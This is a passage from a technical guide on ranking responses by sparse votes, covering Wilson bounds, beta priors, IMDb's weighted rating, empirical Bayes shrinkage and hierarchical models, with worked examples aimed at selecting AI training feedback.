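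Randall Munroe, who draws the web comic *xkcd*, explained the change on Reddit's blog. He gave the example of a comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, which may deserve to rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. At z = 1.96, their Wilson lower bounds are 0.62 and 0.54. He added that a comment wrongly placed near the top would quickly attract more votes, which would correct its rank.

That argument works in only one direction, because a good comment wrongly placed near the bottom gets few readers and so few chances to recover. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) says that the earliest comments still tended to stay on top, which was the problem Reddit had set out to fix. The documentation for Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit, rejects the method for the same reason, since it ignores time and can leave new comments unseen below old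 ones. In a simulation of votes per visitor, *Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) found Reddit's formula slightly worse than plain net votes and worse than a Bayesian average. In an archive of old votes, even the correction Munroe described cannot happen, because no new votes will arrive.

Stack Overflow hesitated for other reasons. Its questions rarely had more than 30 answers, it received fewer votes than Reddit, and ranking an answer above one with a higher score might confuse readers. Users also lost reputation points for downvoting an answer, so downvotes were probably much rarer than on Reddit. This last point matters for much AI feedback. If nobody downvotes, an item with n upvotes has a bound of n/(n + z²), which rises with n, so the Wilson ranking is identical to ranking by number of upvotes. The "Love" reactions on Meta's chatbot have this problem unless someone also counts the messages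 that users saw but did not react to.

Miller lists Yelp and Digg as well as Reddit among the sites that adopted the method, and Cao adds Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site. Programmers at Blender, the open-source 3D graphics project, copied Reddit's functions into their own web software and adjusted them. The method thus spread in large part because people reused working code, along with whatever z value and treatment of unrated items it contained.

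### The dispute on LessWrong

A later LessWrong post, *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, called Miller's method "complicated, poorly motivated, insufficiently parameterized, and founded on frequentist statistics". It proposed fitting an explicit prior to each site and ranking items by their estimated approval rate.

The most important of the four complaints is that Miller's formula has no parameters for the average quality of a site's items or how much it varies, so the same votes get the same score on every site. The post compares an item with five votes for and none against to one with 40 for and ten against. If nearly everything on a site is excellent, the first is probably excellent too, while the second is worse than usual. If most items are poor, the first was probably lucky and the second is a rare success. The spread of quality also matters. With an average approval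 of 50%, a prior worth ten votes, which assumes a narrow spread, gives the two items 67% and 75%. A prior worth one vote, which assumes a wide spread, gives them 92% and 79%.

The Wilson bound's order for this pair depends on z. At z = 1.96, the item with more votes ranks higher, 0.67 to 0.57. At z = 1.28, the value in Reddit's later code, the item with fewer votes ranks higher, 0.75 to 0.72. The order switches at about z = 1.44. This supports the post's complaint that nobody knows how to choose the size of the interval, since z affects the order much as a prior does but doesn't describe anything about the site.

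The complaint about frequentist statistics also matters in practice. Miller says the true approval rate has a 95% chance of being at or above the bound, but Wilson's method only supports the claim that the interval contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. If every item on a site has a true approval rate of 0.3 and three votes, about 2.7% of items will get three favourable votes and a bound of 0.438, which is too high. These errors affect only a small share of items, but those items are at the top of the list. Finding the chance that a particular 3–0 item is good requires a prior for how common good items are.

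Several readers defended the bound. One expected the lower end of a Jeffreys interval to handle small samples better than an estimated average. Another had ranked sellers by their feedback with both the Jeffreys and the Wilson interval and remembered no difference above 10%. The two limits are also close in the running example. In Brown and colleagues' table, the lower Jeffreys limit for C is 0.619, compared with 0.596 for Wilson. Even for A, which has a single vote, the limits are only six points apart, at 0.147 for Jeffreys and 0.207 for Wilson. But both methods pull toward one half on every site, so their agreement is little evidence of how either compares with a prior fitted to the site.

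A better reply was that a fitted prior can be wrong. One reader warned that poorly chosen parameters could make the proposed method "hugely inferior" and asked for a comparison on test data before anyone recommended it. The post's author conceded that the size of the difference on typical data was unknown. Wilson's formula at least needs no past votes to learn from, so it can run on the first day of a new site.

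The two sides also wanted different things from a score. The author objected that a lower bound treats every item as "guilty until proven innocent", whereas a prior gives an unrated item the site's average. Another reader thought new posts should rank higher than either method would place them, so that people would see them and vote. That makes sense for a live forum, but a team choosing training examples from old votes gains nothing by promoting a response nobody has rated. The team may well want to avoid underrating responses as much as overrating them, and a lower bound guards only against overrating.

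Miller moved toward the critics' position in 2012, when he returned to the same problem with a Bayesian method that he said offered "much more flexibility" than his earlier suggestion.

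## Set a prior by hand: beta priors and Bayesian averages

Miller's 2012 method starts every item with imaginary votes that represent a prior. *Ranking revisited*, another guide to sorting by votes, calls them hidden "starter" votes and recommends them because they are easy to understand and program.

The prior is a beta distribution, which gives every approval rate p between 0 and 1 a plausibility proportional to

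p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The two parameters, a and b, are the starter votes for and against. The probability of getting k favourable votes out of n is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), as in the binomial formula. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which just adds their exponents:

p^(a + k − 1) · (1 − p)^(b + n − k − 1)

This is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, and its mean is

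(k + a) / (n + a + b)

With the prior mean μ = a/(a + b) and the prior strength m = a + b, the same estimate becomes a weighted average:

n/(n + m) · (k/n) + m/(n + m) · μ

This is the Bayesian average, in which the prior has weight m/(m + n). With ten starter votes, that weight is 91% for response A, 77% for B, 50% for C and 9% for D.

*DIAG* (2026), a method for producing mathematical preference pairs to train language models, uses this form. It estimates how often questions on each topic yield a usable pair, and pulls the estimates for topics with few attempts toward the overall rate. A separate setting, the prior sample size, controls the strength of this pull.

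The starter votes deliberately bias the estimate. *Estimating true ratings* (2026), a blog post on correcting review scores, also looks for an unbiased correction but ends up with the plain average again. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (Kalina, 2025) explains that some bias can be worth having because it can greatly reduce the variability of estimates from small samples. Suppose a response has a true approval rate of 70% and gets three votes. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the raw average is 26 percentage points. One starter vote each way reduces it to 18, and eight for and two against reduce it to 10. But a prior that suits most responses can be very wrong about an unusual one. If the true rate is 20%, the three errors are 23, 18 and 46 points.

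### The usual defaults

Someone with no opinion about typical approval rates often uses Beta(1, 1), named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. It makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible and adds one vote each way, as *Estimating true ratings* recommends. The main alternative is Harold Jeffreys' Beta(0.5, 0.5), which adds half a vote each way. Its curve is U-shaped, so rates near 0 and 1 are more plausible than rates in the middle. A third default, Haldane's prior, adds no votes and returns the raw average.

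All three priors are meant to be neutral. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that each is flat on a different scale. Laplace's is flat in p itself, Jeffreys' in arcsin(2p − 1), and Haldane's in the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Nothing about voting favors one of these scales over the others. The tutorial chooses between the priors by how they affect its final results.

Kalina calls the term "non-informative" misleading for such priors because they change the estimate. He recommends keeping a and b at 1 or above, since smaller values can put the peak of the posterior at exactly 0 or 1 when there are few votes. He also cites Tuyl and colleagues, who had earlier advised against Jeffreys' prior for samples with no successes. Laplace's prior meets Kalina's recommendation, but after B's three favourable votes its posterior still peaks at 100%, and only a prior with b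 above 1 moves the peak lower. The peak's position matters less for a ranking that uses the posterior's mean.

Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, also prefer Laplace's prior for measuring classifier accuracy, but with reservations. They point out that it is equivalent to two previous observations, which they call "usually a questionable assumption" and which could affect their smaller samples. They found the U shape of Jeffreys' prior implausible for some of their measures.

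### How the prior changes the order

The two defaults differ by only one starter vote in total, but they rank the five responses differently. The table also includes two priors with a mean of 0.8, one worth ten votes and one worth a single vote:

| Response | Votes | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| B | 3–0 | 0.800 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.950 |
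| C | 9–1 | 0.833 | 0.864 | 0.850 | 0.891 |
| D | 85–15 | 0.843 | 0.847 | 0.845 | 0.850 |
| E | 0–0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Order | | D, C, B, A, E | B, C, D, A, E | C, B, D, A, E | B, A, C, D, E |

The reversals are easier to follow if the estimate is written as

μ + (k − μn) / (n + m)

The numerator is the item's surplus, its favourable votes beyond what an average item would get from the same number of voters. Under Beta(1, 1), an average item would get half, so D's surplus is 35 votes and B's is 1.5. Dividing by 102 and 5 puts D 0.34 above the prior mean and B 0.30. Jeffreys' prior reduces the divisors to 101 and 4, which barely affects D but puts B 0.375 above the mean, so B takes first place.

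Beta(8, 2) raises the prior mean to 0.8, which shrinks D's surplus to five votes. D's hundred votes are now mostly evidence that it is slightly better than average. C has a surplus of only one vote, but it comes from just ten voters, which is enough to put C slightly ahead of D. B also passes D, because three favourable votes out of three is further above 80% than 85 out of 100, even after the prior has removed most of the difference. But the top three are within half a percentage point of each other, and one more favourable vote for D would put it above B.

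Under Beta(0.8, 0.2) the average is still 80%, but responses differ far more. About 60% of them have true approval above 90%, compared with about 23% under Beta(8, 2). One favourable vote is then decent evidence that a response belongs to this large group, while D's votes show that D almost certainly doesn't. A therefore rises to second place and D falls to fourth.

With the prior mean fixed at 0.8, the five responses go through six different orders as the prior gets stronger:

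| Prior strength m | Order |
|---|---|
| below 1.25 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 1.25 to 3.1 | B, C, A, D, E |
| 3.1 to 7.5 | B, C, D, A, E |
| 7.5 to 10.2 | C, B, D, A, E |
| 10.2 to 12.5 | C, D, B, A, E |
| above 12.5 | D, C, B, A, E |

When m is much larger than the vote counts, the divisors are nearly equal and the ranking follows the surplus alone. If μ is 0.5, the surplus is half the net votes, so a very strong prior ranks items by net votes, the method Miller criticised in 2009. In his example, with this μ, the item with 55% approval from 10,000 votes overtakes the one with 60% from 1,000 once m exceeds 1,250.

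If every response has the same number of votes, say three, any of these priors gives the same ranking, because the estimate rises with k whatever the value of m. The prior still changes the estimated rates, which matters if a team uses them for more than sorting.

The prior mean also determines where unrated responses rank. Under Beta(8, 2), E has no votes but scores 0.8, which puts it above a response with 70 votes for and 30 against, at 0.71. The estimate separates responses with only votes against, which tied at zero under the Wilson lower bound. One vote against gives a score of 0.73, and a hundred give 0.07.

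Items don't all need the same prior. Miller suggests giving an item with a photo three starting upvotes, if a photo seems to be worth that much, or starting a known author's work at a rate based on the author's record. He makes the ranking cautious with a separate rule, sorting by a low point of the posterior instead of its mean, so new items don't need starting downvotes that would give them a bad reputation. He also lets old votes fade, halving their weight after a chosen time. The prior then regains influence over items that have stopped getting votes, as long as the starting votes don't fade too.

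### Star ratings

In his 2012 article, Miller suggested turning stars into votes, for example by counting four or five stars as favourable and the rest as unfavourable. This counts a three-star rating the same as a one-star rating. His 2014 method keeps the levels separate by using a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The Dirichlet has one parameter for each star level, and these again act as imaginary ratings.

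Miller starts with one imaginary rating at each of the K levels. If an item has N ratings, of which n_j are at level j, the estimated share of people who would choose that level is

q_j = (n_j + 1) / (N + K)

With s_j for the number of stars at level j, the estimated average is M = Σ s_j · q_j. His sorting score is an approximate lower limit for that average:

S = M − z · √[(Σ s_j² · q_j − M²) / (N + K + 1)], with z = 1.65

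On a five-star scale, the five imaginary ratings add up to 15 stars, so M is a Bayesian average with a prior mean of 3 and a strength of 5. A single five-star rating gives M = 20/6, or 3.33, and S = 2.40. With 50 ratings of five stars and 50 of four, M is 4.43 and S is 4.32.

Disagreement among raters lowers S but not M. Twelve four-star ratings have the same average as nine five-star and three one-star ratings, so M is 3.71 for both. S is 3.36 for the first item and 3.04 for the second, because more varied ratings make the average less certain.

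Miller also estimated how many ratings a site needs before it shows an average to the nearest half star. For a 90% interval half a star wide, it needs about 31 ratings if they are all five stars, 81 if they are spread evenly over the levels, and 168 if they are split between one star and five stars. Annotation projects rarely collect nearly that many ratings per item. If five annotators all give five stars, the interval is still about 1.4 stars wide.

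The equal imaginary ratings assume that a typical item gets three stars, just as Laplace's prior assumes 50% approval. Real ratings are often higher. In *Social Success of Perfumes* (Vasiliauskaite and Evans, 2019), most average ratings were between 3.5 and 4 out of 5. A better set of imaginary ratings would follow the site's usual mix of stars. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a similar option for evaluating language models. It sorts a model's answers into categories, gives each category a value and reports the posterior mean. The prior can use category counts from an earlier, similar test.

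### IMDb's weighted rating

The best-known Bayesian average is probably the one that IMDb, the film database, published for its list of the 250 top-rated films. A programmer with the username luckyshot (2013), in *Bayesian Rating algorythm*, posted a copy:

weighted rating = v/(v + m) · R + m/(v + m) · C

R is the film's average rating out of ten, v is its number of votes, and C is the general average, which was 7.0 at the time. m is the minimum number of votes for a place on the list, which IMDb set to 25,000. IMDb counted only votes from regular voters. *imdb top*, a program that rebuilds the list from IMDb's public data, quotes a later version of the text with the same formula and minimum.

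A film with an average of 9.0 from 5,000 votes scores

(5,000 × 9.0 + 25,000 × 7.0) / 30,000 = 7.33

A film with an average of 8.5 from 500,000 votes scores 8.43. The first film would need 62,500 votes at its current average to match that. The list's minimum of 25,000 votes would have excluded it anyway. That minimum also gave every listed film's own average at least half the weight in its score.

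IMDb called the result a true Bayesian estimate. Vasiliauskaite and Evans show what has to be true for that description to fit. They assume that individual ratings of a film follow a normal curve around its true average, with standard deviation σ, and that the true averages of different films follow another normal curve, with standard deviation τ. The formula then gives the posterior mean if

m = σ² / τ²

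If individual ratings of a film vary by about two points, m = 25,000 implies that films' true averages vary by only about 0.013 points. That can't be right, since the first 25 films on IMDb's 2025 list ranged from 8.6 to 9.3. If true averages varied by one point, m would be 4. IMDb's value makes more sense as an editorial choice to favour widely seen films, which also makes the list harder to manipulate, but it would be a poor choice for estimating quality from a few votes.

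IMDb no longer discloses its method. By 2025, it said only that the list used a formula based on the number of ratings and the ratings from regular users, and that films still needed 25,000 ratings. It also doesn't disclose how it calculates the score on each film's page. In *The "weighting"*, a filmmaker posting as VaDirector (2024) complained to IMDb that a film's score had fallen from 6.7 to 4.1, although its plain average was 5.8. Staff replied that some votes count for more than others, and that publishing the exact method would make it easier to manipulate.

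A pull toward 7.0 would have raised that film's score, so something else must have lowered it. *How one-star and ten-star votes break IMDb's user score*, an analysis of 85 million votes on 73,000 films, supports the same conclusion. Shrinkage toward 7.0 would have raised most scores, because a film with a score of 6.3 was near the middle of the range. Yet the official score was below the plain average for almost four in five films.

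### Choosing the prior strength

The prior mean is relatively easy to choose, because a site can use its overall approval rate. The prior's strength is harder to choose, and people often base it on vote counts.

IMDb reused its vote minimum as the prior weight. This is simple to explain, and an item that only just qualifies gets equal weight from its own votes and the prior. Using a minimum alone is cruder. *Of bayesian average and star ratings* considers putting every product with fewer than k ratings at the bottom, but finds no obvious way to choose k and notes a problem with niche products. If every book on a subject has fewer than k ratings, the rule doesn't help anyone choose between them. Similarly, when feedback is sparse, a minimum high enough to make averages reliable would exclude most responses, while shrinkage can still rank them.

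Another approach bases m on the typical number of votes. *Building Better Ratings with Bayesian Averages* recommends that an item with fewer ratings than average score close to the general mean. Setting m to the average number of votes does roughly that, but popularity is usually so uneven that it matters whether the average is a mean or a median. The five responses have a mean of 22.8 votes and a median of 3. With a prior mean of 0.8, setting m to 22.8 ranks them D, C, B, A, E, while setting it to 3 ranks them B, C, A, D, E. The rule also makes m grow with the site's audience. If traffic doubled, an old response with ten votes would move closer to the general mean even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

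Vasiliauskaite and Evans used a more elaborate version for perfumes. They chose the threshold m so that perfumes above it had, on average, one standard deviation more reviews than perfumes in general, which gave m = 92. Only about a fifth of the rated perfumes in their launch-date table had that many ratings, so for most of the others the prior counted for more than the perfume's own ratings. They also calculated the general mean from perfumes above the threshold. If popular perfumes are better than obscure ones, that mean is too high for perfumes with few ratings, which it affects most.

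These rules all measure how much attention items get, not how much their true approval rates differ. A beta distribution has variance μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so anyone willing to guess the standard deviation of true approval rates, τ, can calculate

m = μ(1 − μ)/τ² − 1

With an average approval of 80%, a standard deviation of 5 percentage points gives a strength of 63 votes, 12 points gives about 10, 20 points gives 3, and 28 points gives about 1. The guess at the standard deviation still matters a great deal, since this range covers all six orders in the earlier table. But it is a guess about the responses rather than the size of their audience, and a team can check it against the votes on its other responses.

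## Fit the prior from the data: empirical Bayes

An analyst using empirical Bayes estimates the spread of approval rates from the votes on many responses instead of guessing it, then uses the resulting prior to score each response.

Observed averages vary because some responses are better and because each average contains some luck. An analyst can use the binomial model to estimate how much variation luck adds, subtract it, and treat the rest as real differences. If little variation remains, the prior should be strong.

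### Subtracting the part due to chance

Suppose that every response has n votes and that approval rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, so that m = a + b. The variance of the observed shares, k/n, is the variance of the true rates plus the average variance due to chance:

Var(k/n) = μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1) + [m/(m + 1)] · μ(1 − μ)/n

Collecting the terms gives

Var(k/n) = [μ(1 − μ)/n] · [1 + (n − 1)r], with r = 1/(a + b + 1)

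The average of the observed shares estimates μ, and their variance then gives r and m. Statisticians call this the method of moments, because it matches the mean and variance of the model to those of the data.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for correlated votes, but here r measures agreement that comes from a response's quality. Herding raises r too, which makes the fitted prior too weak.

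Take a site where a thousand responses have five votes each and the average share is 0.8. If all the true rates were equal, the variance of the shares would be 0.16/5, or 0.032. Suppose it is actually 0.050. Then 1 + 4r = 1.5625, so r is 0.141 and the prior strength is 6.1. If the variance is 0.035 instead, r is 0.023 and the strength is 41.7. These two priors give the five responses in the running example the following scores:

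| Response | Votes | Variance 0.050 (m = 6.1) | Variance 0.035 (m = 41.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 0.828 | 0.805 |
| B | 3–0 | 0.866 | 0.813 |
| C | 9–1 | 0.862 | 0.819 |
| D | 85–15 | 0.847 | 0.835 |
| E | 0–0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Order | | B, C, D, A, E | D, C, B, A, E |

The observed shares have similar standard deviations in the two cases, 22 and 19 percentage points. Subtracting the variation due to chance leaves standard deviations of 15 and 6 points for the true rates, and that difference is enough to move B from first place to third.

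With one vote per response, n − 1 is zero and the variance is μ(1 − μ) for any r. A team can use such votes to estimate the average approval rate, but not how much responses differ. Most thumbs ratings of chatbots come one per response, so a team that has only those would need several people to rate each response in a sample before it could fit a prior strength. *DIAG* calls its topic scores empirical Bayes, although only the prior mean comes from the data.

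A similar problem arises when a language model learns from answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer's reward with the average for that question. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, trained models on mathematics with 64 questions per batch and four answers per question. They pulled each question's average toward the batch average, which made the training updates less noisy and gave better results than plain averages.

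In their theory, the best weight on the batch average is the chance variance divided by the total variance, which is m/(m + n) in the beta-binomial model. But their working formula estimates the variance of the real differences from the variance of the observed averages, without subtracting the chance variance. In the example with a variance of 0.035, the formula would give the batch average about 47% of the weight instead of 89%.

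### Unequal vote counts

Real responses have different numbers of votes, so there is no single n to put in the formula. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which looks for the a and b that make the whole set of vote counts most probable. For each response, the beta-binomial model averages the binomial probability over all the approval rates in the prior:

P(k out of n) = C(n, k) · [a(a + 1)…(a + k − 1)] · [b(b + 1)…(b + n − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)]

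The first bracket has k factors and the second has n − k. A bracket with no factors equals 1. A computer adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all responses and adjusts a and b until the total stops rising.

With μ = 0.8, the probability of three favourable votes out of three is 0.67 if m is 1 and 0.51 if m is very large. For two out of three, the probabilities are 0.14 and 0.38 respectively. Unanimous votes are therefore evidence for a weak prior (small m), and split votes are evidence for a strong one. A single vote has the same probability for every m, so responses with only one vote help estimate μ but not m.

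In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975), Efron and Morris applied maximum likelihood to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. They used normal distributions instead of the beta and binomial. The city with the highest raw rate had a very uncertain estimate, and shrinkage moved it to twelfth place.

The normal distribution is a poor approximation for two or three votes, so *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) uses the exact binomial distribution. Its method estimates a shrinkage rule's average squared error from the counts, and remains valid when the counts are small and unequal.

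### The baseball test and Stein's theorem

The classic evidence for shrinkage comes from baseball, where early estimates can be checked against later results. A batting average is a player's hits divided by official attempts, called at-bats, so it resembles an approval rate. Efron and Morris took the averages of 18 major league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an unusual player to make the test harder for shrinkage.

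The variance of the 18 early averages was 0.0049, and chance alone would have produced about 0.0043. Efron and Morris's formula therefore gave 21% of the weight to each player's own average and 79% to the group average, as if the prior were worth about 170 at-bats. Total squared error, on a scale that makes chance variation about equal for all players, fell from 17.56 to 5.01. The new estimates were more accurate than the early averages for 15 of the 18 players. In 1972 the statistician John Tukey had said that such methods would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practice.

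The formula came from work by Charles Stein and his student Willard James. Suppose that x₁ to x_N are independent, normally distributed measurements of N quantities, all with the same known variance σ². The James–Stein estimate of quantity i is

x̄ + [1 − (N − 3)σ²/S] · (xᵢ − x̄), where S = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

S measures the observed spread, and (N − 3)σ² is slightly less than the spread that chance alone would produce. With four or more quantities, these estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are.

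The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof for the simpler version that shrinks toward zero. With σ² = 1, the raw measurements have an expected total error of N. Shrinkage reduces this error by the expected value of (N − 2)²/S, which is always positive and largest when the measurements are close to zero.

This guarantee doesn't hold for votes. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) cites a 1971 result that no shrinkage estimator beats the raw averages for every possible set of binomial rates. One reason is that if every response had a true approval rate of 0 or 1, the raw averages would be exactly right, and moving them would add error. Real approval rates are rarely so extreme, and baseball hits are binomial too, so shrinkage will probably still help with votes.

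Shrinkage can also lower the total error while making the estimate for an unusual item worse. Clemente's early average was .400, and his average for the rest of the season was .346. Shrinkage moved his estimate to .290, which was slightly further from .346 than his early average was. In a simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, nine of the ten true values were between −0.8 and 1.9, and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the tenth value.

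The remedy is to cap how far an estimate can move from the item's own average. With a cap of one standard deviation, Clemente's estimate would be .334, and the group would lose only about a tenth of the benefit. A similar cap could protect an unusual response that a minority of users values, though with only three votes, one standard deviation still allows a large move.

### Which responses to pool

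The analyst has to decide which responses are similar enough to share a prior. *On The Problem of Relevance in Statistical Inference* (2020) argues that analysts usually assume this similarity, though it is questionable in most real problems. Its method fits a separate prior for each case from the cases most relevant to it, so cases with different circumstances can have differently shaped priors.

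Suppose half of a site's responses are programming answers, with an average approval of 90%, and half are poems, with an average of 60%. Within each half, true rates have a standard deviation of five points. Separate priors would have strengths of 35 for the programming answers and 95 for the poems. A single prior would have a mean of 75% and a strength of only 6.5, because the gap between the two topics would count as variation between individual responses. B's three favourable votes would give it an estimate of 83% under the single prior, compared with 61% under the prior for poems if it were a poem, or 91% under the prior for programming answers if it were one of those.

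Separate priors need enough responses in each topic. An alternative is to keep one pool and predict the prior mean from what the analyst knows about each item. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, did this for the accuracy of language models on topics with few test questions. They first trained a regression model to predict accuracy from a description of the topic, which language model was answering and how confident it was. For each topic, they then averaged the prediction with the observed accuracy, using the weight

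A/(A + σ²) on the observed accuracy

Here σ² is the variance in that topic's accuracy due to chance. A is the average squared gap between observed and predicted accuracy, minus the part due to chance, or zero if that is negative. Better predictions make A smaller, which keeps the estimates for topics with few questions closer to their predictions.

The team tested four language models on a range of datasets. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the combined estimates had about 30% less squared error than plain averages and 20% less than the regression alone. The improvement was mainly on small topics. On one set of text-generation tasks, plain averages did slightly better than the combined estimates. Removing the topic descriptions from the regression made little difference, but removing the language model's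 identity or its confidence made the estimates clearly worse.

For chatbot responses, useful features might include the topic or the type of request. Length is a riskier choice. If long responses have had higher approval, a prior based on length would give a long response with one vote a higher score than a short one with the same vote. A model trained on those scores would learn to write long responses even where voters had given little evidence that length helped.

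Head-to-head choices complicate pooling further, because how certain an item's score is also depends on which opponents it faced (Ragain, Peysakhovich and Ugander, 2018, *Improving pairwise comparison models using Empirical Bayes shrinkage*).

### Two peaks in one pool

A beta distribution with a and b above 1 has a single peak. If a pool mixes two kinds of item, the fitted curve may peak where there are few items. *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) reports this problem in a larger version of the baseball test. Brown used the first three months of the 2005 season to predict batting averages for the rest of it, for batters with at least 11 at-bats in each period. Many of them were pitchers, who hit poorly because teams don't choose them for their batting. Pitchers averaged .153 in the first three months, while other players averaged .255.

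Brown compared several predictions by their squared error, setting the error of the raw averages to 1 in each group:

| Prediction | All batters | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the group | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Prior fitted by moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Prior fitted by maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Full hierarchical model | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 |
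| Prior of flexible shape | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |

Even predicting the general mean for every player was better than using each player's raw average. With all batters in one pool, the best method was nonparametric, meaning it makes no assumption about the shape of the prior. It partly separated the pitchers from the other batters by their low averages, and so pulled their estimates less toward those of the others.

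Separating the two groups was a simpler remedy. Within each group, the mean alone was hard to beat, and the differences between the shrinkage methods for non-pitchers were probably too small to last from season to season. The flexible prior lost its advantage among the pitchers, probably because there were only 81 of them. An analyst who knows what divides the items should therefore fit a separate prior to each group, and reserve flexible priors for large pools where the groups are unknown.

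Baseball also fits the method's assumptions better than voting does. Brown checked whether players' monthly hits behaved like independent draws at a constant rate and found that they roughly did. Votes influenced by earlier votes would fail that check because they aren't independent.

### Vote counts that depend on quality

Fitting one prior to all responses assumes that the number of votes is unrelated to approval. This is false on a site that puts popular responses first, because good ones attract more voters. Even the prior mean then depends on how the analyst calculates it. In the running example, the four responses with votes have 98 favourable votes out of 114, or 86%, which mostly reflects D because it has most of the votes. The mean of the four approval rates is 94%.

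In Brown's data, pitchers averaged about 25 at-bats and other players 158. Maximum likelihood gives more weight to players with many at-bats, whose abilities were relatively similar, so it underestimated the spread in ability and pulled almost everyone to nearly the same value. The method of moments weighted players more equally when estimating the spread and had about a third less error.

Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, found the opposite relationship in data on American neighbourhoods. Neighbourhoods with few poor children had noisier estimates of how well such children did as adults, but children there also tended to do better, so ordinary shrinkage pulled those estimates too low. For a few measures, choosing neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by the raw ones.

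To fix this, Chen lets the mean and spread of the prior vary with the precision of the estimate. In simulations based on these data, this method achieved over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error on all 15 measures. Ordinary shrinkage achieved 70% on average and as little as 40% on some.

A simple version for votes fits a separate prior mean for each range of vote counts. Suppose responses with up to five votes average 70% approval and those with more than fifty average 85%. With a strength of 6.1 for both, B scores 0.80 and D scores 0.85, so D ranks above B, the reverse of their order under the common mean of 0.8. Chen's own method assumes the estimates are roughly normally distributed, so it would need adapting for responses with two or three votes.

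### Too few responses, and an uncertain prior

A variance calculated from a small pool is unreliable. In the example with five votes per response and an expected variance of 0.035, the variance calculated from a sample of 20 responses would typically be off by about 0.012, which is nearly the whole difference between the two priors in the first table. About 40% of such samples would show no more variation than chance predicts, which would make the fitted prior infinitely strong and give every response the same score.

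The running example is an extreme case. Its four averages vary less than chance alone would predict, so maximum likelihood gives an infinite prior strength and scores all five responses at 0.86. The data on 18 baseball players also left the strength very uncertain. The simple method of moments gives about 370 at-bats, while the James–Stein formula gave 170 from the same data. Nguyen and colleagues show that with just one item, maximum likelihood finds no finite a and b, and its limiting estimate is the raw average.

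The best remedy is a larger pool, perhaps including earlier votes from the same site. Even with a thousand responses of five votes each, the plausible range for the strength in the example would run from about 20 to several hundred. But the example's five responses keep the same order throughout that range, so the fit would be precise enough to rank them. If no more data are available, setting the strength by hand is safer than estimating it from a few responses.

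Treating the fitted μ and m as known makes the scores look more certain than they are, even when the fit is reasonable. Under the James–Stein chapter's formula, allowing for uncertainty in μ and m in a group the size of the baseball sample would make Clemente's 95% interval about 1.6 times as wide. Fogliato and colleagues used intervals designed to account for fitting the prior, which were about 20% narrower than intervals from each topic's own data. Most sets of these intervals contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, against a target of 95%. Those rates are averages over topics, so intervals for unusual topics could be much less reliable.

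A full hierarchical Bayesian model accounts for the uncertainty in μ and m. It gives both of them priors, uses all the votes to calculate how plausible each combination is, and averages each response's estimate over the combinations, weighted by plausibility. Suppose μ is fixed at 0.8 and, given the votes, m = 6.1 and m = 41.7 are equally plausible. B's score would be the average of 0.866 and 0.813, and D's the average of 0.847 and 0.835. Both are about 0.84, so there would be no good reason to rank either one first.

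*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a hierarchical model to estimate how often language models answer correctly. Each domain has its own mean and strength. The mean has a beta prior, and the strength has a gamma prior, which covers all positive numbers. Subdomains share information only within a domain. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends hierarchical models for evaluations that stop testing some items early, because these models give more stable estimates when items have very different numbers of trials.

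The extra layer corrects only for uncertainty about μ and m. The hierarchical model in Brown's test also assumed that players' abilities followed a single bell curve and were unrelated to their number of at-bats. On the full pool, its error was 0.884 times that of the raw averages, almost as high as maximum likelihood's, and it needed separate groups just as much.

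## Choose what to sort by, and test it

The posterior for a response covers a range of plausible approval rates, but sorting requires one number per response. The posterior mean is the usual choice. A low or high percentile of the posterior, or the probability that the response is among the best, may suit some purposes better, and these can rank the same responses differently. The right choice depends on what the list is for and how much harm a mistake would do, neither of which can be determined from vote counts.

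### The cost of rating a response too high

Miller makes the cost explicit in his 2012 article. He asks where an item would belong in a list of items whose true approval rates were all known. Let X be the item's score and p its true rate. If X is too low, the loss is p − X. If it is too high, the loss is L(X − p), where L is the number of times worse it is to overrate an item than to underrate it by the same amount. With f for the posterior density, the expected loss is

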